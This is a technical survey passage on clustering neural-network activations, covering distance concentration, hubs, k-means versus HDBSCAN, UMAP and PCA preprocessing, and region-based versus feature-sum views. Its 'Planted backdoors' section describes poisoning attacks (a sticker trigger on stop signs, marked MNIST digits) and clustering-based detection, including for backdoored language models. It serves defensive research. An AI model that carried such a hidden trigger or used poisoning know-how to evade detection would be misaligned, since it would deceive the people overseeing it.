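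Faint noise can undo much of this benefit. If each of the other 748 directions has a twentieth of the variance of the main ones, D_eff rises from 20 to about 151 and the spread falls to 5.8%. Durrant and Kabán study data in which each coordinate is a weighted sum of a few hidden factors plus independent noise. They prove that distances don't concentrate as long as the factors' total contribution grows at least as fast as the number of coordinates. They identify coordinates that contain only noise as a key cause of concentration.

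They also show that a large number of hidden factors doesn't by itself make distances concentrate. In one simulation, the number of independent factors grew with the number of coordinates, and distances stayed spread out. The weights were random numbers between 0 and 3, so each factor raised or lowered all the coordinates together. About 75% of the variance therefore lay along one shared direction, which puts D_eff below 2. Distances do concentrate when the factors are independent and their weight vectors are perpendicular. A network that stores many independent features in nearly perpendicular directions would be closer to this second case.

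### Hubs

High dimensions also make some vectors near neighbours of very many others. In *Hubs in Space*, Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) count how often each point appears among the k nearest neighbours of the other points. The average count is always k, but in high dimensions a few points, called hubs, have very large counts and many others have counts near zero. Skewness measures this asymmetry and is 0 for a symmetric distribution. For 10,000 normally distributed points and k = 5, the skewness of the counts was 0.1 in 3 dimensions, 2.1 in 20 and 19.2 in 100.

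Hubs tend to lie near the centre of the data. In 768 dimensions, the normal vectors above all lie about 27.7 from their mean and about 39.2 from each other. An extra vector placed exactly at the mean would be about 27.7 from all of them, so it would be the nearest neighbour of nearly every vector. Real hubs are less extreme, but even a vector only slightly closer to the mean than most is more likely to be a nearest neighbour of other vectors.

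Across 50 real datasets, Radovanović and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.62 between the number of dimensions and the skewness. Dimension had a weaker effect than in their synthetic data, and they connect this difference to the lower intrinsic dimension of real data.

Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, looked for hubs in five language models of about seven billion parameters each. When they compared the models' internal vectors with one another, they generally found hubs that were neighbours of many vectors without being similar to them in any useful sense. Such hubs appeared even in some cases where distances did not concentrate, so a wide spread of distances does not rule them out. They advise against comparing vectors this way without a method for reducing hubness. The hubs in the models' next-token predictions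 were harmless, because they were common tokens such as "the", which are often reasonable guesses.

### Why density suffers more than centroids

Suppose we have two groups of 1,000 vectors in 768 dimensions. Within each group the coordinates are independent with standard deviation 1, and the two group means are 10 apart. Two vectors from the same group are typically √1,536 ≈ 39.2 apart, and two from different groups √1,636 ≈ 40.4, or 3% more. If we pick a vector and compare its distances to a random member of its own group and a random member of the other, the one from the other group is nearer about 16% of the time.

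Comparing the vector with the two group means works far better. Only its position along the line between the means matters, as the formula for the k-means boundary shows, because the random variation in the other 767 directions cancels out. A vector ends up on the wrong side only if it lies more than five standard deviations from its own mean towards the other, which happens for about one vector in 3.5 million. K-means has to estimate the means, but averaging 1,000 vectors makes the random variation in each coordinate about 32 times smaller.

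HDBSCAN uses no such averages, so each neighbour adds its own random variation in all 768 directions. Even so, a rough calculation suggests that about 99% of the vectors have a nearest neighbour from their own group. This is consistent with *The Curse Revisited* (2021), which argues that neighbour relations can remain correct when noise dominates the distances. But the other 1% is about 20 vectors, and HDBSCAN can join two groups through a single short link. With m = 10, a typical core distance in this example is about 37, but the groups would already join at about 36, when only a few per cent of the vectors count as dense, so there would be very few vectors to split into groups.

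A hub makes this worse. If one vector lies halfway between the two means, about 28 from every other vector, then its mutual reachability distance to any other vector equals that other vector's core distance, which is the largest of the three numbers compared. Vectors from both groups therefore connect to the hub as soon as the distance threshold reaches their core distance, so the groups never form separate clusters.

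Density is also hard to measure locally. If data fill a cube evenly, a smaller cube containing 1% of the data must be 10% as wide as the full cube in two dimensions, 63% as wide in ten and 99.4% as wide in 768. A core distance in 768 evenly filled dimensions therefore reflects density across almost the whole dataset rather than density near the vector.

K-means has its own problem with small clusters, because each vector helps determine the centroid it is compared with. Suppose d-dimensional standard normal data, which has no real clusters, is divided arbitrarily into groups of s vectors. The squared distance from a vector to its own group's centroid averages d(1 − 1/s), compared with d(1 + 1/s) for another group's centroid. With d = 768 and s = 10, the difference averages about 154, with a standard deviation of about 25, so Lloyd's algorithm would leave almost any such division unchanged.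 With 1,000 vectors per cluster, the average difference is only 1.5, so a large k needs a correspondingly large sample.

The developers of HDBSCAN give similar warnings about dimension. One researcher found the hdbscan library far too slow on GPT-2 small's embedding matrix, which holds a 768-number vector for each token in the vocabulary. In a forum comment, the researcher reported that the library's maintainer advised against running any density-based method directly on that many dimensions and recommended using UMAP first. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions* in the HDBSCAN documentation, the algorithm can do well on data with up to about 50 or 100 dimensions, but performance can drop significantly beyond that, depending on the dataset. "Performance" may mean speed here, since the question is about "claimed performance". A separate answer about accuracy explains that separating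 dense areas takes more data in higher dimensions. A faster implementation, such as the GPU version suggested in reply to the forum comment, would shorten the running time but wouldn't reduce the amount of data needed.

### The common offset

A small calculation shows how strongly the component shared by residual-stream vectors, which Rumbelow subtracts, can distort angles. Suppose that every vector is the sum of a shared part of length 3 and an individual part of length 1, and that all these parts are perpendicular to one another. The cosine similarity of any two vectors is then

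(3 × 3) / (3² + 1²) = 0.9

even though their individual parts have nothing in common. Subtracting the mean removes the shared part and leaves similarities of about 0.

The offset can also put neighbours in the wrong order. If a third vector's individual part points the same way as the first vector's but has length 3, the similarity between these two vectors is 12/(√10 × √18) ≈ 0.894, slightly below the 0.9 for two unrelated vectors. After we subtract the shared part, the related pair has a similarity of 1 and the unrelated pair 0.

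Centring does not change Euclidean distances, because the mean subtracted from every vector cancels when we take the difference between two vectors. It therefore makes no difference to standard k-means or to HDBSCAN with Euclidean distance, but it matters when we use cosine similarity or rescale vectors to length one.

### Large coordinates and the first token

In many transformers, a few coordinates take much larger values than the rest. If such a coordinate is nearly constant across tokens, it adds to the common offset and has little effect on Euclidean distance. If it varies, it can dominate the distance. With one coordinate of standard deviation 50 and 767 of standard deviation 1, the first accounts for 77% of the average squared distance. D_eff is then about 1.7, so the distances don't concentrate, but they depend mostly on that one coordinate. The low effective dimension is therefore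 useful only if that coordinate is informative.

The vector at the first token of a text is also often unusual, and can be many times longer than the others. In a model that reads from left to right, the first token can attend only to itself, so its vector does not depend on the rest of the text. If every text starts with the same special marker, the vectors at that position are identical. K-means will usually give them their own centroid, just as the best two-cluster solution isolated the stray point at 30. Identical vectors have a core distance of 0, so HDBSCAN treats them as infinitely dense. With either method, the most distinct cluster may therefore reflect only its members' position in the text.

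### Preparing the vectors

Removing first tokens should be the first preparation step, because they can distort the mean that is later subtracted. Suppose each text has 128 tokens, ordinary vectors lie 25 from their common centre in perpendicular directions, and first-token vectors lie 3,200 away in a direction of their own. Including the first tokens shifts the overall mean by 3,200/128 = 25. Subtracting that mean adds the same offset of length 25 to every ordinary vector, so the cosine similarity between any two of them is 0.5 instead of 0. Removing the first tokens loses only what the model computes at that position, which matters if the study is about that position.

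Centring keeps all Euclidean distances but changes the angles between vectors. It removes the component the vectors share, so it also removes anything that is true of every input in the sample. If all the texts are in French, for instance, the part of the vector that represents French may disappear. Rumbelow finds the direction of the centre by averaging vectors rescaled to length one, so a few very long vectors have little influence on it. They can still affect how far along that direction the centre lies, because that distance depends on the raw vectors.

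Rescaling each coordinate by its standard deviation stops one coordinate from dominating, but it also enlarges coordinates that hardly vary and changes the angles between feature directions. The UMAP documentation's *Frequently Asked Questions* recommends normalising by default, but advises against it when the coordinates have a meaningful relationship, as latitude and longitude do. Neurons or coordinates in one layer may well have such a relationship. Whitening, a stronger version, rescales the principal directions until all have equal variance. That raises D_eff to the full 768 and brings back the concentration in the first table, so it is a poor preparation for HDBSCAN.

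Normalising each vector to length one, as in spherical k-means, makes Euclidean distance rank neighbours in the same order as cosine similarity, which helps when software offers only Euclidean distance. Normalising after centring also places every vector at the same distance from the origin, so no vector can become a hub just by being shorter. Radovanović and colleagues found that cosine distance on normally distributed data was an exception to the strong hubness they observed elsewhere, although they don't expect most real data to behave this way. However, normalising gives a vector close to the centre, which may be mostly noise, as much weight as a long one.

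Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions with the most variance and drops the rest. In the example with two groups of 1,000, the variance along the line between the means is 1 + 5² = 26, compared with 1 in every other direction, so PCA keeps that line. With 50 dimensions left, vectors in the same group are about 10 apart and vectors in different groups about 14. That is a difference of 41% instead of 3%, which gives HDBSCAN a much better chance of separating the groups.

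PCA can also discard the direction that separates a rare group from the rest. If only one vector in 1,000 belongs to the second group, the group adds about 0.1 to the variance along that direction, bringing it to 1.1, compared with 1 in other directions. PCA could easily drop a direction with so little extra variance. PCA is not guaranteed to remove hubs either. Radovanović and colleagues found that reducing dimensions may not be an easy fix for them.

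### The dispute over UMAP

UMAP can reduce activations to fewer dimensions than PCA because it doesn't have to preserve distances. It links each vector to its nearest neighbours, with the number set by `n_neighbors`, then arranges the vectors in a few dimensions to keep linked ones close and push others apart. It measures each vector's links relative to the distance to its nearest neighbour, so a vector in a sparse region can have links as strong as one in a dense region. This keeps much of the neighbourhood structure but discards most of the information about density, even though HDBSCAN relies on density to find clusters.

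The strongest evidence for the combination in UMAP's own documentation comes from MNIST, a dataset of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixel values. The UMAP documentation's *Using UMAP for Clustering* compares several pipelines using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when the clusters match the ten digits exactly and about 0 when they match no better than chance:

| Pipeline | Share of images clustered | Adjusted Rand index, all images | Adjusted Rand index, clustered images only |
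|---|---|---|---|
| K-means with k = 10, all 784 values | 100% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| PCA to 50 dimensions, then HDBSCAN | 17% | 0.05 | 0.998 |
| UMAP to 2 dimensions, then HDBSCAN | 99% | 0.92 | 0.93 |

HDBSCAN ran with the same settings after PCA and after UMAP. After PCA it clustered only one in six images, almost all of them correctly. After UMAP it clustered nearly all the images with only a modest loss of accuracy. This shows that UMAP can make density usable where PCA does not. The comparison is weaker evidence of HDBSCAN's advantage over k-means, because k-means ran only on the raw pixels. According to the documentation, k-means is a poor choice after UMAP because UMAP's clusters are often not round, but the comparison doesn't test this. The results also may not carry over to activations, which may vary continuously, whereas MNIST has ten distinct classes known in advance.

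The same UMAP documentation calls the practice "somewhat controversial". Besides losing density, UMAP can split a single group in the data into several. A small `n_neighbors` makes this more likely, because the layout then follows chance patterns among a few neighbours, so the MNIST example raises it from the default of 15 to 30. The example also sets `min_dist`, the minimum spacing between points in the layout, to 0, which packs each group more tightly. This helps HDBSCAN, but a cluster's tightness in the layout is then partly a result of the settings. UMAP also finds neighbours in the original space, so any hubs there affect the layout.

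Practitioners also disagree about whether to use PCA before UMAP. The UMAP documentation describes a typical pipeline that uses PCA to reduce vectors with more than 300 dimensions to 50, UMAP to reduce those to between 10 and 20, and then HDBSCAN to cluster them. A reply in *Does my clustering pipeline make sense?*, a discussion on the UMAP project's forum, says that UMAP can handle 512 dimensions without PCA. It also suggests running UMAP twice, once with two dimensions for the plot and once with more for clustering, so that the clustering isn't limited to two dimensions.

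Whether UMAP runs before or after HDBSCAN also affects how to interpret the clusters. *HDBSCAN is Surprisingly Effective at Finding Interpretable Clusters*, a post about the decoder directions of SAEs for GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B, describes UMAP as preprocessing in one place and as a way to plot finished clusters in another. UMAP could have created the clusters if it ran first, but not if HDBSCAN had already found them using cosine similarity on the full vectors. A commenter on the post called UMAP outdated and recommended PaCMAP instead, but any method that rearranges points in fewer dimensions can distort them.

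Some software is designed around one side of this dispute. The fast_hdbscan documentation presents the library as a replacement for hdbscan on low-dimensional data such as UMAP's output. GraphHDBSCAN* runs on a sparse graph of the data, and its documentation claims that it works on very high-dimensional data without UMAP or PCA. Avoiding the projection removes one source of false groups, but a graph built from near neighbours may still contain hubs.

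A researcher who uses UMAP can check two of its clusters against the original vectors by computing their centroids in the full space and projecting new vectors from both clusters onto the line between the centroids. Two separate peaks in the distribution of projections support a real division. A single peak suggests that UMAP may have split one group in two, although groups that curve around each other can also overlap on a straight line. The vectors must be new because even an arbitrary division looks well separated when the projected vectors were also used to compute the centroids, as with the clusters of ten above.

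## Theory of clusters when activations are sums of features

K-means and HDBSCAN give each activation vector at most one label, so if a vector is a sum of several features, they cannot return those features separately, even when distances between vectors are informative. How much this matters depends on how networks arrange their activations, which researchers still dispute.

### A worked example with colour, language and grammatical role

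Suppose a network represents a colour word by its colour (ten possible values), the language of the sentence (French or English) and its grammatical role (five values). Each of these 17 values has its own direction of length one, and all 17 directions are perpendicular. The vector for a word is

x = 10 · colour + 3 · language + 1 · role

where "colour" stands for the direction of that word's colour, and likewise for the other two. All 100 combinations are equally common.

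A property with n equally likely values and weight w adds w²(1 − 1/n) to the variance. Colour therefore contributes 90, language 4.5 and role 0.8, for a total of 95.3. The best k-means solutions are:

| k | Clusters | Remaining squared error per vector | Variance removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | the ten colours in any two groups | 85.3 | 10.5% |
| 10 | one per colour | 5.3 | 94.4% |
| 20 | one per colour and language | 0.8 | 99.2% |
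| 100 | one per combination | 0 | 100% |

With k set to 2, k-means splits the vectors by colour rather than language, because any division of the colours into two groups reduces the variance by 10, while dividing by language reduces it by only 4.5. With ten clusters, each is half French and half English. Language first appears as a division within colours ("red in French", "red in English"), and role appears only when the number of clusters approaches 100. Full separation takes 100 clusters for 17 feature values, and with 20 independent yes-or-no features it would take about a million. Real text contains only some of the possible combinations, so the number would be smaller, but many combinations would be too rare to get a centroid of their own.

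HDBSCAN has the same difficulty. Two vectors that differ only in role are about 1.4 apart, two that differ only in language about 4.2, and two that differ only in colour about 14.1. Suppose many vectors share each combination, with slight variation among them. As the distance threshold falls, the data split into ten colours, then each colour into two languages, and then each of those groups into five roles. If the vectors of each combination stay connected down to a distance of 0.5, the 100 combinations have the highest total stability. If they stay connected only down to 1, the 20 colour-and-language groups do. None of the 130 clusters below the root of the tree is the set of all French vectors.

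We can still recover the language direction from the centroids. With k = 20, subtracting the centroid of "red in English" from that of "red in French" leaves 3 · French − 3 · English, and the other nine colours give the same difference. We could also cluster in rounds. After finding the ten colours, we subtract each vector's centroid from it and run k-means on the remainders with k = 2, which gives French and English. Another round with k = 5 gives the roles, so 17 centroids are enough to describe all three properties. This works because the properties combine freely and have very different weights. In a real network, we would not know how many rounds to run, and mistakes in one round would affect the next.

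### K-means as a dictionary with one active entry

A dictionary method rebuilds each vector from a stored set of vectors, x ≈ Dz, where the columns of D are the stored entries and z lists how much of each to use. K-means is the case in which the entries are the centroids and z contains a single 1 and otherwise zeros:

minimise Σₓ ‖x − Dz‖², where z has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1

In k-means, assigning a vector to its nearest centroid chooses z, and moving the centroids to their cluster means improves D. K-means uses one entry with a fixed coefficient for each vector, while an SAE can use several entries and give each any positive coefficient. The fixed coefficient also matters when a feature varies in strength. If some words have a colour weight of 5 instead of 10, an SAE can halve a coefficient, but k-means needs extra centroids to represent those words accurately.

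*SplInterp* (2025) shows that an SAE, like k-means, divides activation space into regions. Each region contains the inputs that activate the same set of features, and the SAE applies one affine map (a linear map plus a constant) to all of them. With 17 features, of which exactly three are active at a time, there are 680 possible sets. K-means is simpler because it maps everything in a region to a single point. The paper also shows that the most accurate model with one affine map per region combines clusters like those of k-means with a separate PCA inside each cluster. This model can reconstruct vectors more accurately than an SAE partly because it learns new directions for every region. An SAE reuses its directions across regions, which allows it to have one feature for French instead of a separate French feature for each colour.

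An essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of articles on interpretability, draws a similar contrast with coloured shapes. A network could have one neuron for each colour-shape pair, or separate neurons for colours and shapes. The essay treats these as two different sets of features. In either case, k-means with enough clusters describes the data in terms of colour-shape pairs.

Rumbelow measured how much of a real activation one dictionary entry can capture. He replaced each activation at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with the mean direction of one of 203 regions, scaled to fit, which explained 53% of the variance. K-means allows less freedom because it doesn't rescale the centroid for each activation. The region's label alone carries at most log₂ 203 ≈ 7.7 bits.

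Larger dictionaries retain more information, but the amount grows slowly with dictionary size. Rumbelow trained linear classifiers to recognise attributes of texts, such as topic and sentiment, from the share of each text's tokens that fell in each region. With 203 regions, the classifiers reached 82% of the accuracy of classifiers trained on the activations, and with 20,295 regions they reached 90.5%. The classifiers trained on activations were right 95.9% of the time, so if guessing would score 50%, the 203 regions kept about 62% of their improvement over guessing and the 20,295 regions kept about 80%. These results also favour clustering more than a test on single tokens would, because a text with many tokens supplies many region labels.

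### Colour pairs in Gemma-2-2B

The colour, language and role example follows an argument by Rumbelow, who expects coarse regions to group activations that share their heaviest feature and finer regions to split along progressively lighter features. A small experiment tested this on 300 prompts such as "40 (blue) red". Each prompt had a number, a colour in brackets and a different final colour, with both colours drawn from red, blue and yellow. This gives six ordered colour pairs, with 50 prompts for each. Exemplar Partitioning then grouped the activations at the final token.

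At a coarse setting it produced three regions, which matched the final colour exactly. Their adjusted Rand index against the six pairs was 0.567, the score for a grouping that matches the final colour and ignores the bracketed one. With seven regions, agreement with the pairs rose to 0.988. With 29 regions it fell to 0.463, because the regions now divided the pairs. None of these groupings isolated the bracketed colour. In a second version, yellow appeared only in brackets. Yellow never got its own region, but at a finer setting it split both the red and the blue regions.

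With three regions, the nearest was always the final colour and the second nearest was the bracketed one, so recording the distance to every centroid can keep some of the information that a single label discards. The experiment illustrates the argument, but it does not show how often this happens in natural text, because the prompts all follow one template and Rumbelow set the threshold using the same prompts.

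Even when fine regions separate a light feature, a person may not notice it. If every member of a region is the word "red" in the same grammatical role, the obvious description is "red", which leaves out the role. Rumbelow suggests comparing a region with its neighbours, for instance by subtracting their centres from its own and interpreting the difference. In the worked example, this would reveal the language or the role.

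### The polytope view

The objection assumes that the features are the right units of description. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) proposed using regions of activation space instead. Their argument starts with ReLU neurons, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Each neuron divides the space into an "on" side and an "off" side, separated by a flat boundary. Together, the neurons of the later layers cut the space into many pieces called polytopes, each with its own set of "on" neurons. Within one polytope, those layers apply a single affine map. Crossing a boundary switches one neuron, so neighbouring polytopes usually have similar maps, and a group of them may share a meaning.

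A nonlinearity can make a combination of features matter beyond what each feature does alone. Let r be 1 for red words and f be 1 for French words, with each 0 otherwise, and suppose a later neuron computes max(0, r + f − 1). It outputs 1 for red words in French and 0 for everything else, so its output is not a sum of separate effects of red and French. Black and colleagues describe clustering as a dictionary with one active entry, and concede that this is not ideal for breaking a network into parts. But if every combination of features interacts with the nonlinearities differently, each combination behaves like a feature in its own right. A cluster for "red in French" would then describe something the network uses.

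They derived three predictions from this view:

- **Regions have one meaning even where directions have several.** HDBSCAN found mostly single-meaning clusters in GPT-2 small and in the image classifier InceptionV1. However, many of the directions that they found with non-negative matrix factorisation, which expresses vectors as sums of non-negative parts, also had a single meaning.
- **Boundaries are denser between different kinds of input.** In a trained image classifier, activations from images of different classes had more boundaries between them, per unit of distance, than activations from the same class. The difference was small but grew in later layers, and an untrained network did not show it.
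- **A direction keeps its meaning until it crosses many boundaries.** This held only in part. Shrinking an activation took it through a dense shell of boundaries, but enlarging one often changed the predicted class where boundaries were sparse.

The clusters are weak evidence for the polytope view over the view that activations are sums of features. In the worked example, the vectors are pure sums of features, yet each of the 100 combinations forms a cluster with a consistent meaning. Black and colleagues expected any algorithm that groups sufficiently close activations to find such clusters. The boundary densities are more specific to the polytope view because they concern what later layers do with the vectors. Black and colleagues were unsure whether the added complexity was worthwhile, and they left open how to extend the view to attention, which multiplies vectors from different tokens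 together.

### Mixtures of factor analyzers

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, use regions and directions together. Their method, a mixture of factor analyzers, models each vector in region k as

x = μ_k + W_k z_k + ε

Here μ_k is the centre of the region. The columns of W_k are directions along which vectors in that region vary, and the entries of z_k measure how far x lies along each of them. In the model, these entries follow a standard normal distribution, and ε is noise, independent in each coordinate. Shafran and colleagues gave every region ten directions and trained models with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions.

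Training begins by running k-means on a random sample of four million activations and using the centroids as the initial centres. The initial directions are random. Gradient descent then adjusts the centres, directions, noise and relative sizes of the regions to maximise the likelihood of 100 million activations under the model.

A vector can belong partly to several regions. The share for region k, called its responsibility, is

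R_k(x) = π_k p(x | k) / Σⱼ π_j p(x | j)

where π_k is the overall share of vectors in region k and p(x | k) is the probability density of x under that region. This density depends on the region's shape, so a vector can lie far from the centre along one of the region's own directions and still fit well. If we remove the directions, make the noise equal in all coordinates and give all regions the same size, the region with the highest responsibility is simply the one with the nearest centre, as in k-means.

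When one region has nearly all the responsibility, the model splits the vector into the centre μ_k and the offset W_k z_k. In the worked example, ten regions with five directions each would be enough to rebuild every vector, because language varies along one dimension and role along four. The offset would therefore keep the language and role information that a colour label discards. But the model would learn the language direction ten times, once per colour, with nothing to indicate that the ten are the same. It also might not separate language from role, because rotating the columns of W_k and the coordinates z_k together leaves the model unchanged. Only the subspace that the columns span is well defined.

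In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, Shafran and colleagues found mostly readable regions and offsets, and the method outscored SAEs in most of their benchmark settings.

### K-subspace clustering and very small autoencoders

K-subspace clustering also allows variation within a cluster. Each cluster is a low-dimensional subspace through the origin, and a vector joins the subspace that leaves the smallest remainder,

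‖x − P_k x‖²

where P_k x is the point in subspace k nearest to x. The algorithm then refits each subspace to its members and repeats. If the subspaces are lines, this is a dictionary with one active entry and a free coefficient. With larger subspaces, a vector has several coefficients, but they all belong to the same cluster.

When applied to SAE decoder directions, as in Levinson's study, the method can find groups of related features only if their directions overlap. In the worked example, all 17 feature directions are perpendicular, so any division into groups no larger than the subspaces' dimension fits perfectly, and the method could not separate colours from languages.

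Very small SAEs also reach the middle ground, but by limiting a method that allows several features at once. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) looked for kinds of reasoning step in models that write out their reasoning before answering. They averaged the activations over each sentence and trained SAEs with only 5 to 50 features, far fewer than the number of dimensions in the activations. These were Top-K SAEs, which keep only the K largest feature values and set the rest to zero. The number of features represents the expected number of kinds of step, and K limits how many a sentence can contain. Venhoff and colleagues assumed between one and three per sentence, and describe the result as a subspace clustering method.

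In the worked example, 17 features with K = 3 can represent every vector exactly, while K = 1 needs 100 features. Small dictionaries also seem repeatable. When Venhoff and colleagues trained a 15-feature SAE five times from different random starts, an average of 93.3% of features matched between runs, compared with about 30% in earlier work on large SAEs. This repeatability makes the features less likely to be accidents of training, but a k-means solution with ten colour clusters could be just as repeatable and still fail to separate the languages.

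### Observations that would separate the two pictures

Clear gaps between clusters do not favour regions over sums, because a sum of features with distinct values also produces gaps. More useful observations compare different parts of the space:

| Observation | Sums of shared features | Regions with their own structure |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the French and English centroids | the same for every colour | varies by colour |
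| Subspaces of variation inside regions | shared by many regions | different in each region |
| Dimensions along which the worked example varies | 14 | up to 99, if each combination has its own direction |
| Effect of adding the French direction | similar everywhere | depends on the region |

*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) tests the dimension count by training transformers on data generated by five independent factors. Representing all combinations jointly would take 3⁵ = 243 dimensions, while representing the factors separately would take far fewer. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance, down from about 100 before training. The result held for vectors with up to 480 entries, so the networks could have used the joint representation but did not. This is strong evidence for sums in that setting, but the factors were independent by design, whereas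 topic, language and grammar are correlated in natural text.

Results for the mixture model are less consistent. Shafran and colleagues tested whether changing selected parts of an activation changed Gemma-2-2B's answers as intended. When the target was a named entity's continent, country or language, using only the region centres worked about as well as using centres and offsets together. But when the target was the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question, accuracy was 80% with both and 39% with centres alone. A researcher who kept only cluster labels would probably miss information such as answer position.

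SAE features can themselves behave like clusters. Levinson calls a group of features a "tiling artifact" if they cover different parts of one underlying variable without representing a mixture. In eight of his 13 groups, position within the fitted shape predicted the next word no better than the best single feature. Tiling would explain this result, but a poorly fitted shape could too.

The last row of the table concerns how later layers use a vector, which may differ from how the vector is built. Hoang and colleagues found that few SAE features had a consistent effect across contexts, which is evidence against purely additive use but is compatible with additive storage. In the red-and-French example, the layer stores red and French as a sum, and the later neuron responds only to their combination. A dictionary of features would then be the shorter description of the layer, but a cluster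 for the combination would match what that neuron detects.

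## Tests in which the correct groups are known

A clustering is easiest to judge when the researcher already knows which vectors belong together. In some experiments, researchers create a known group by changing what the network learns. In others, they compare the clusters with labels that the network never received, such as the speech sound in each slice of a recording.

### Planted backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a network. For example, the attacker adds photographs of stop signs with a small sticker to the training data and labels them as speed limit signs. The trained network still recognises ordinary stop signs but classifies any stop sign with the sticker, which is called the trigger, as a speed limit sign.

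Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, proposed a way to find the planted examples. They reasoned that a network gives real speed-limit signs and stickered stop signs the same label for different reasons, and that its activations should reflect this. Activation Clustering has five steps:

1. Train the network on the suspect data.
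2. Record the last hidden layer's activation vector for each training example, and sort the vectors by label.
3. Reduce the vectors for each label to ten dimensions with independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions.
4. Run k-means with k = 2 on each label separately.
5. Decide whether either cluster consists of planted examples.

Chen and colleagues also tried DBSCAN, Gaussian mixtures and affinity propagation, but k-means did best on speed and accuracy.

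The planted examples in the main test were MNIST digits marked with a small pattern in one corner and labelled as the next digit up. When they made up 10% of each class, the method classified 99.97% of examples correctly as planted or genuine, with an F1 score of 99.96%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged examples that are planted) and recall (the share of planted examples that are flagged). The same procedure on raw pixels reached only 58.6% accuracy and an F1 of 15.8%, even though flagging nothing would have been 90% accurate. The separation therefore came from the network's processing. The method also found every planted example among traffic signs and film reviews.

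K-means can isolate a small group only if it lies far enough from the rest. Suppose planted examples make up a share p of a class and their mean lies a distance D from the mean of the genuine examples, which follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ along their widest direction. Separating the planted examples lowers the squared error per vector by p(1 − p)D². Cutting the genuine examples through the middle lowers it by about 0.64(1 − p)σ². The planted examples therefore get their own cluster roughly when

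D > 0.8σ / √p

The required distance is 1.4σ when p is 33%, 2.5σ when p is 10% and 8σ when p is 1%. The raw-pixel results fit this pattern, since accuracy rose to 90.8% when planted examples made up 33% of each class. Chen and colleagues report no detection results below 10%, so their near-perfect scores may not extend to rarer groups.

Step 5 is necessary because k-means returns two clusters for a clean class as well. Chen and colleagues compared three ways of telling clean and poisoned classes apart, using ten classes in both versions:

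| Check | Poisoned classes | Clean classes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of examples in the smaller cluster | 9–29% | 30–47% |
| Silhouette score | 0.09–0.33 | 0.07–0.11 |
| Removed examples that a retrained network gives their original label | 0–5% | 57–100% |

The silhouette score is (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is a vector's average distance to its own cluster and b is its average distance to the other cluster. It is near 1 for tight, distant clusters and near 0 for overlapping ones. For traffic warning signs it was 0.09 with or without poisoned examples, so it could not have revealed the attack. Cluster size is only slightly more reliable. The poisoned warning signs split 29 to 71, almost the same as the 30 to 70 split in a clean class of handwritten fours. Only the third check, which retrains the network without the suspect cluster, separated clean and poisoned classes by a wide margin.

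Clustering does not always produce such separation. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) later tested k-means and agglomerative clustering on three code-generating language models, and neither method isolated the planted samples.

Other language-model results are more favourable, though some are hard to compare with Chen's. In *Backdoor Collapse* (2025), inputs with triggers form groups away from ordinary inputs in the final layer of a backdoored Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The evidence is a t-SNE plot. Like UMAP, t-SNE can exaggerate gaps, so we cannot judge from it how accurately k-means or HDBSCAN would find these groups in the original vectors. A survey, *Security and Privacy Challenges of Large Language Models* (2024), describes CUBE, a defence that uses HDBSCAN to separate poisoned text from clean text and so does not have to assume exactly two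 groups.

*Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning* (2025) compares k-means with a Gaussian mixture on models that process both images and text. It clusters samples by a single number that measures how widely the model spreads its attention. The two algorithms' F1 scores were within 0.3 points of each other on most benchmarks. The choice between them makes little difference when two groups are already well separated along one dimension.

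Two-cluster k-means is still in use. *SCRUB-FL* (2026), a defence for models that many participants train together without pooling their data, applies it to each class. It also looks for outliers with a second method, spectral signatures, and treats a sample as suspicious if either method flags it.

### Speech sounds in HuBERT

Speech provides a test with many more groups. A phone is a single speech sound, such as the "s" in "sun". Software can label each short slice of audio, or frame, with its phone by aligning a transcript with the recording. *HuBERT* (2021) used such labels to score k-means clusters of a speech model's activations.

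HuBERT learns by predicting the cluster labels of hidden stretches of audio. In the first round of training, these labels came from running k-means with 100 clusters on MFCCs, a standard 39-number summary of the sound in a frame. For the second round, k-means grouped 768-dimensional vectors from the sixth layer of the first-round model into 500 clusters. Because the full dataset did not fit in memory, the researchers fitted mini-batch k-means to a random 10% of it, in batches of 10,000 frames, using k-means++ initialization and 20 random starts.

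Their main score, phone-normalised mutual information (PNMI), is the share of the uncertainty about a frame's phone that its cluster label removes:

PNMI = 1 − H(phone | cluster) / H(phone)

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A score of 0 means that the cluster label gives no information about the phone, and 1 means that it settles the phone completely. In a separate test on 100 hours of speech, the scores were:

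| Vectors | 100 clusters | 500 clusters |
|---|---|---|
| MFCCs | 0.253 | 0.287 |
| HuBERT layer 6, first round | 0.575 | 0.686 |

These scores were stable. The standard deviation across ten runs of each setting was at most 0.012, and increasing the amount of speech from one hour to 100 raised the average by at most the same amount. Elsewhere the paper reports a score of 0.637 for 500 clusters on the same layer, still more than twice the corresponding MFCC score.

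The test is partly circular, because HuBERT is trained to predict k-means labels. But the layer-6 clusters match phones much better than the MFCC clusters that served as training targets, so the model did more than reproduce its targets. In the first-round model, the last few layers scored far worse than the middle ones, perhaps because they had learned to reproduce the poor MFCC clusters.

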